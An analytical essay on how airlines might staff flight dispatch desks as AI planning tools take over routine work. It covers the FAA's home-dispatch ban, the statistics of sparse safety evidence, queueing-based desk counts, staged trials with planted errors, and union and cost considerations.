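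The FAA could not put a value on the safety benefits of banning home dispatching, because no accidents had been associated with the practice and nobody knew how common it would become without a ban. It expected the ban to impose no costs, since no airline still used home dispatching. The federation of transport unions supported the rule in its comments and asked for minimum security standards at the temporary sites that airlines may use in an emergency.

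### What "no accidents" is worth

If Republic's home dispatchers handled 150 flights every day from August 2020 until the ban, which is a generous estimate, they handled about 200,000 flights. By the rule of three, no accidents in 200,000 flights shows only that the accident rate was probably below 1 in 67,000. At a rate of 1 in 67,000, an airline with 1,500 flights a day would have an accident every six or seven weeks.

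Dispatch errors rarely lead to accidents, so a programme of this size would probably have no accidents even if it were much more dangerous than normal. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that dispatching from a centre contributes to one accident in 10 million flights.

| Effect of working from home | Accidents expected in 200,000 flights | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 98% |
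| Ten times the risk | 0.2 | 82% |
| A hundred times the risk | 2 | 14% |

The clean record makes a hundredfold increase unlikely but barely helps distinguish a tenfold increase from no change. Someone who thought those last two equally likely before the programme should be about 54% confident after it that working from home made no difference.

The two incidents are also weak evidence against home dispatching. Captains sometimes struggle to reach dispatchers at a centre too, and nobody published how often. A fair comparison would have needed to count these problems for both groups on similar flights and shifts, since an airline might give its home dispatchers the quieter ones.

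That comparison was feasible. If captains failed to reach a dispatcher promptly on 1 flight in 1,000 when the dispatcher was at the centre, and on 2 in 1,000 when the dispatcher was at home, then after 100 days at 150 flights a day the home group would have about 30 failures, against 15 on an equal number of flights from the centre. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than one time in 50. Lost connections, late handovers and amended releases would have been just as easy to count.

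The FAA raised the ceiling from 20% to 60% without publishing any such figures, so neither the airlines nor the unions could settle the argument with data. Twin-engine operators, by contrast, agreed on the measure in advance and reported their results against it for years, and their permissions grew. Congress ended home dispatching by statute, so the FAA cannot restore it on its own, even if better evidence appears. An airline that lets an AI tool take over more of a dispatcher's reading or flight following should decide what to count before the first desk starts using it, and publish the counts before asking to go further.

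## From proven reliability to dispatcher numbers

After an airline has counted its tool's errors, it still has to decide how many dispatchers it needs, and US law gives it no formula. Section 121.395 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires "enough" qualified dispatchers at each dispatch centre to ensure proper operational control of each flight, and section 44748 of the U.S. Code requires "a sufficient number" on duty at all times to do so. Neither sets a ratio of flights to dispatchers or a limit on a dispatcher's workload.

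The words "at all times" narrow the choice. An airline with ample staff on a normal afternoon would fail to comply if the people on duty could not control every flight during a storm, so a comfortable average workload does not show compliance.

### How regulators judge "enough"

Under draft FAA guidance, inspectors decide whether an airline's system of operational control provides an adequate level of safety, but the draft gives no workload figure. An inspector who finds the system inadequate reports the facts to the airline's principal inspector, who negotiates a solution and can amend the operations specifications if the airline refuses. Without a numerical limit, the inspector has to base the case on what they saw during the inspection.

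The standard for charter flights is looser. Charter airlines must have adequate staff to give crews the information they need for a safe flight, but their flight following centres do not have to monitor flights in the air.

Indonesia's Directorate General of Civil Aviation is more explicit about workload. In its 2018 instructions for inspectors, *Petunjuk Teknis Peraturan Keselamatan Penerbangan Sipil Bagian 8900-6.12*, it asks airlines to assign enough people for both normal and non-routine operations. Dispatchers should have time to both plan and follow flights, and should not double as clerks or maintenance officers if that harms their main work. If possible, inspectors should visit at peak times, in bad weather or during non-routine operations. However, the instructions contain no staffing ratio.

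It is uncertain whether any country limits how many flights a dispatcher may handle. China's Ministry of Transport's *大型飞机公共航空运输承运人运行合格审定规则* (2024), the operating rules for airlines with large aircraft, has a chapter on dispatchers' qualifications and duty hours, but a limit on hours does not restrict the number of flights handled in that time. The international dispatchers' federation reports that in some countries one person oversees hundreds of flights a day, which suggests that some regulators set no effective limit.

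US airlines cannot make up for thin staffing with planned overtime. Under an FAA legal interpretation, an airline may keep a dispatcher past ten hours if emergency weather prevents the relief dispatcher from reporting, but it may not have a contingency plan that schedules dispatchers past the limit in advance. An airline that expects a few very bad days each year therefore needs extra dispatchers for them.

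### Published workload figures

The Airline Dispatchers Federation's *The other half of the flight deck* gives the clearest figure, 30 to 40 flights a shift for a typical desk at a large US airline. This is not a recommended maximum. The federation says dispatchers at regional airlines follow fewer flights at a time but often have to think harder about each one because they have less automation.

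Airlines publish little about dispatcher staffing. American Airlines' *Integrated Operations Center* (2024) reports that the centre dispatches more than a million mainline flights a year and has nearly 1,700 staff in more than 20 teams, but does not give the number of dispatchers. It does report that each load planner, who works out aircraft weight and balance, handles more than 13,500 departures a year, or about 68 a shift over 200 shifts. A dispatcher with 38 flights a shift would handle 7,600 a year over the same number of shifts.

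There appears to be no published time study of dispatch tasks, so nobody outside the airlines can say how long a release takes to prepare or how much time a tool saves. There are signs that some desks are already too busy. Rosenkrans (2016), in *Operational Control*, lists task saturation among the problems that US dispatchers highlight in voluntary reports, though such reports cannot show how common task saturation is.

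An airline can do its own time study. Observers could time each release, call and amended release on separate samples of calm and stormy shifts, and software logs could supply the remaining data. The study should start before the airline buys a tool, because afterwards there is no baseline unaffected by it.

### A model of desks

With those times, the airline can estimate how many desks it needs in a given hour:

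*desks = minutes of work in the hour ÷ (60 × share of the time a dispatcher may be busy).*

Suppose an airline releases 60 flights an hour and has 120 in the air. Each release takes 8 minutes, and each airborne flight needs 1 minute of attention an hour. If dispatchers may be busy at most 60% of the time, each desk supplies up to 36 minutes of work an hour.

| Situation | Release work | Flight following | Total minutes | Desks |
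|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no tool | 60 × 8 = 480 | 120 × 1 = 120 | 600 | 17 |
| Calm, tool halves release time | 60 × 4 = 240 | 120 × 1 = 120 | 360 | 10 |
| Storm, tool working | 60 × 4 = 240 | 120 × 4 = 480 | 720 | 20 |
| Storm, tool down | 60 × 8 = 480 | 120 × 4 = 480 | 960 | 27 |

The times are invented, but they fit the published workload. A two-hour flight would take 10 minutes of a dispatcher's time in calm weather, so 38 flights would take 380 minutes, or 63% of a ten-hour shift.

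The 60% limit is also an assumption, and it matters a great deal. At 50%, the calm day without a tool needs 20 desks, and at 70% it needs 15. Some slack is necessary because calls and alerts do not arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, where tasks arrive at random, vary widely in length and wait their turn,

*average wait = average task length × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share).*

If tasks average 4 minutes, a new one waits on average 6 minutes when the dispatcher is busy 60% of the time, 16 minutes at 80% and 36 minutes at 90%. Dispatchers put urgent calls first, so a captain who is short of fuel would wait less. But an aircraft with 20 minutes of spare fuel can't wait long for a dispatcher.

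### Why the worst day sets the number

An airline that looked only at calm days would conclude that the tool lets it close 7 of its 17 desks. If a storm then arrived while the tool was down, each of the remaining 10 desks would have 96 minutes of work per hour.

The airline could delay departures, as airlines do during outages, but dispatchers would still have to follow the 120 flights already in the air. Following them through the storm takes 480 minutes of work an hour. With 10 desks, dispatchers would be busy 80% of the time even if they released no flights. To stay within the 60% limit, the airline needs 14 desks for the airborne flights alone.

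It also needs those 14 people close by. An on-call dispatcher cannot log in from home, because the 2024 ban on home dispatching has no exception for a storm at the destination. If reserves take an hour to travel in, the people already in the building have to handle the work until they arrive.

The tool therefore changes where people wait more than how many the airline needs:

| | At desks on a calm day | On call | Total |
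|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| With the tool | 14 | 13 | 27 |

An airline may already accept fewer than 27 and cancel flights on its worst days. With 17 desks in the storm and no tool, it could release about 16 flights an hour instead of 60. That is a legitimate choice if managers make it in advance and dispatchers are free to stop departures, but passengers bear the disruption.

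The total could fall if the tool were dependable enough in storms for the airline to plan for 20 desks instead of 27. Suppose the tool is down for 1 hour in 1,000 and storms affect 1 hour in 20. If outages and storms were unrelated, they would coincide about once every 20,000 hours, or a little over two years. Storms also put extra load on computers and networks, so they would probably coincide more often. A second planning system that shares no servers, supplier or data feed with the first would help more than a better version of the same tool.

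The number of desks also has to be converted into a number of jobs. A desk that is open around the clock needs 8,760 hours of cover a year. A dispatcher who works 200 ten-hour shifts supplies 2,000 hours, but the opening briefing and handover take perhaps an hour a shift, which leaves 1,800. The desk therefore needs about five people, while a desk that opens for one shift a day needs about two. Closing a quiet night desk can look attractive for this reason, although the night dispatcher may be the only person covering a whole region.

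Reserves must also know the work they take over. The Code of Federal Regulations allows an airline to use a dispatcher only after determining that they are familiar with all essential operating procedures for the part of the operation they handle. A reserve who normally plans flights to Hawaii cannot take over a Gulf Coast desk in a thunderstorm unless the airline has qualified them for it and keeps them in practice.

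### A staged path to fewer posts

An airline can move from a proven tool to lower staffing in five stages. For each stage, it should write down in advance the conditions for starting and stopping, and how it would return to the earlier staffing. The table is a proposal, and airlines would need to choose their own figures.

| Stage | Test before starting | Stop if | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, usual desks | Sound results on recorded storm days and simulated outages | The tool presents old data as current, or makes a serious error that nobody can explain | Switch the tool off, since dispatchers have never relied on it |
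| Advice to dispatchers, usual desks | The tool meets the error limit for its task, with storm days counted separately | An unsafe release follows the tool's advice, or dispatchers miss too many planted errors | Withdraw the advice the same day |
| Usual desks, with saved time spent on checking | Logs show how many minutes the tool saves per release | Dispatchers catch fewer planted errors than before | Go back to the earlier procedure |
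| Slightly more flights per desk on calm days, reserves on call | Dispatchers perform as well at the higher load in a simulator | Dispatchers miss more errors or captains wait longer | Reserves reopen the closed desks |
| Fewer posts, by attrition first | A year at the higher load, including a storm season, and a successful outage drill | The airline can no longer fill the desks its worst day requires | Stop reducing posts, recall trained staff and cut the schedule until enough are back |

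A planted error is a mistake that the airline deliberately puts in a plan to see whether the dispatcher notices it. Before the captain receives the release, a separate program must remove any planted error the dispatcher missed. The airline should not use the results to discipline individuals, or dispatchers will have good reason to oppose the test.

If dispatchers spend some of the saved time on checking, the airline can measure how much the checking helps. Suppose the tool cuts a release from 8 minutes to 4, and dispatchers use 2 of the saved minutes to compare the route with current radar and read the original text of the most important notices. Each release now takes 6 minutes, and the calm day needs 14 desks, the same number the airline needs to follow its flights through a storm. If the extra checking catches many more planted errors, the airline knows what it would lose by giving those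 minutes up. If it catches no more, the airline has some evidence that it could use them differently.

Other work can also take up the time a tool saves. In its advisory document, the FAA accepts that some airlines give dispatchers extra duties such as crew scheduling, aircraft assignment and customer service, as long as these do not impede operational control. If an airline has dispatchers rebook passengers in the minutes its tool saves, their workload rises again, and the airline should count that work in the model.

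The first increase in flights per desk should be small. Going from 38 to 42 flights a shift would let an airline with 1,500 flights a day run 36 desks instead of about 40. Dispatch managers, not commercial staff, should decide which days count as calm, using a written rule based on the forecast. If the forecast worsens during the shift, the reserves should come in before the storm arrives.

An expiry date on each permission would stop a trial from becoming permanent by default. The FAA left such dates out of its later permissions for home dispatching.

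### Why every change in staffing needs its own trial

A dispatcher may miss a different share of the tool's mistakes depending on the number of flights on the desk. Suppose the tool makes a serious error on 1 flight in 10,000. The miss rates below are invented.

| Flights per shift | Minutes per flight | Dispatcher's miss rate | Errors that get through, at 1,500 flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 16 | 50% | One every 13 days |
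| 42 | 14 | 60% | One every 11 days |
| 60 | 10 | 80% | One every 8 days |

The tool is equally reliable in every row. Months of shadow mode would not reveal the difference, because dispatchers' workload stays the same throughout.

Dispatchers with more flights can be expected to miss more problems, because they have less time for each flight, are interrupted more often, and may look at a flight only when the software flags it. Closing desks also leaves fewer people in the room, a milder form of the isolation that the Airline Dispatchers Federation warned of when it opposed home dispatching. Going from 40 desks to 36 isolates dispatchers much less than working alone at home would, but each closed desk removes someone who might have overheard a problem or taken over a flight.

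An airline should also avoid changing the tool and the staffing in the same month. If dispatchers then miss more errors, nobody can tell whether the new version's advice was more persuasive or the desks were too busy.

A trial can be quite short if it uses planted errors. Suppose dispatchers miss 10% of them at 38 flights a shift, and the airline wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% at 42 flights. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 540 planted errors at each workload. With one error per shift and half of its 40 or so desks at each workload, it would reach that number in 27 calm days. Counting real unsafe releases would take far longer because they are so rare.

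The airline also needs a rule for ending the trial early. It could review results from the busier desks in batches of 40 errors, about two days' worth, and stop if dispatchers missed 11 or more in any batch. If the true miss rate were still 10%, this rule would wrongly stop the trial only about 2% of the time over its 13 complete batches. If the rate had doubled to 20%, the rule would end the trial early about 90% of the time. A threshold of 8 misses would end more than 40% of trials in which the miss rate was still 10%, and managers would soon start overruling it.

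These calculations assume that the planted errors are unrelated and the days are calm. They do not show how dispatchers at the busier desks would cope when a forecast is wrong and the reserves are still on their way in, so the airline should also rehearse that situation in a simulator. The drill should start with the reduced number of desks, switch the tool off without warning and measure how long the dispatchers take to check every airborne flight.

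### What each side wants

No US airline appears to have published a plan to cut dispatchers because of AI, and Alaska Airlines disclaimed any such aim when it introduced Flyways. But airlines have an interest in cutting labour costs. Unions also remember the dispute over home dispatching, which the Transport Workers Union saw as a way to save money. The Transportation Trades Department, in *TTD Supports FAA Proposed Rule to End Unsafe Practice of Remote Aircraft* (2026), called it concerning that the FAA's permissions had grown with each extension. Dispatchers could reasonably fear that a small increase on calm days would grow in the same way.

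*The other half of the flight deck* gives the federation's position that "human-in-the-loop dispatch is a safety floor, not a ceiling." This defends the dispatcher's role but does not protect their time, because an airline with one dispatcher for 100 flights would still have a human in the loop. Unions would have a stronger safeguard if they negotiated a maximum number of flights per desk, a minimum number of reserves and access to the trial results.

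Cutting posts may save less than either side assumes. An airline with 1,500 flights a day needs about 73 dispatchers if each handles 38 flights a shift and works 200 shifts a year. At $135,000 each, the federation's illustrative mid-career figure for a large passenger airline, their pay comes to nearly $10 million a year, or $18 a flight. Cutting seven posts would save about $950,000 a year before benefits.

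Alaska's estimated fuel saving of roughly a million gallons a year would be worth $2.5 million at an assumed $2.50 a gallon, and the airline achieved it without cutting posts. Having fewer dispatchers could also cost money. If an avoidable diversion cost $20,000, an invented figure, 47 more a year would cancel the saving from cutting the seven posts. At the earlier rate of one diversion per 400 flights, that would be about 3.5% more diversions.

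Managers may still favour the cut, because the savings on pay appear in the next budget, while an extra diversion is hard to trace to a dispatcher's heavy workload. Suppliers can sell a tool more easily if it promises to save labour. Unions lose members when posts are cut, so they have a reason to reject even a sound trial. Dispatchers have mixed interests, since a tool that takes over routine reading could relieve the overload some of them report.

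### Pay, training and the supply of dispatchers

The federation publishes illustrative US pay for 2026, including premium pay but not bonuses:

| Employer | Entry | Mid-career | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional or charter airline | $48,000 | $72,000 | $95,000 |
| Major passenger airline | $78,000 | $135,000 | $195,000 |
| Cargo airline | $82,000 | $145,000 | $210,000 |

Most dispatchers start at a regional airline and move to a major one after three to seven years. Cutting posts at major airlines by not replacing people who retire or resign would protect the dispatchers who already work there. Much of the harm would fall on regional dispatchers, who would wait longer for the better-paid jobs they had trained for.

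Attrition is slow, which helps safety by giving the airline time to notice problems. If 5% of the 73 dispatchers leave each year, the airline loses about four a year and needs nearly two years to shed seven posts. But the airline does not choose who leaves, and the dispatchers who retire have the most experience of planning around storms without the software, so they may be the best at spotting its mistakes. The airline should record how they handle difficult days and have them train their successors before they leave.

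Replacing dispatchers is also slow. According to the federation, most newcomers need six months to a year to qualify and find a job, and most airlines then have them work four to eight weeks under a senior dispatcher before they sign their own releases. An airline that finds in June that it has cut too many dispatchers could not fix the shortage by hiring beginners before the summer storms end. It could recover faster if it had kept former dispatchers qualified while they worked in other jobs, such as training or managing the operations centre, and had left the closed desks equipped.

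There is little evidence on whether the United States has a shortage of dispatchers. PolicyRisk's *FAA Keeps Dispatcher Certification Paperwork Flying* (2025), a summary of an FAA notice, gives an average of 1,020 students in dispatcher courses. Some students fail or never take a dispatch job, and there appears to be no published count of vacancies to compare the figure with.

A local shortage would still matter, because an unfilled post raises the workload just as a deliberate cut does. If an airline with 1,500 flights a day could staff only 36 of its 40 desks, each desk would handle about 42 flights, the same load as in the trial, but nobody would be measuring what dispatchers missed. The airline should reduce its schedule or call in reserves until it has done the trial.
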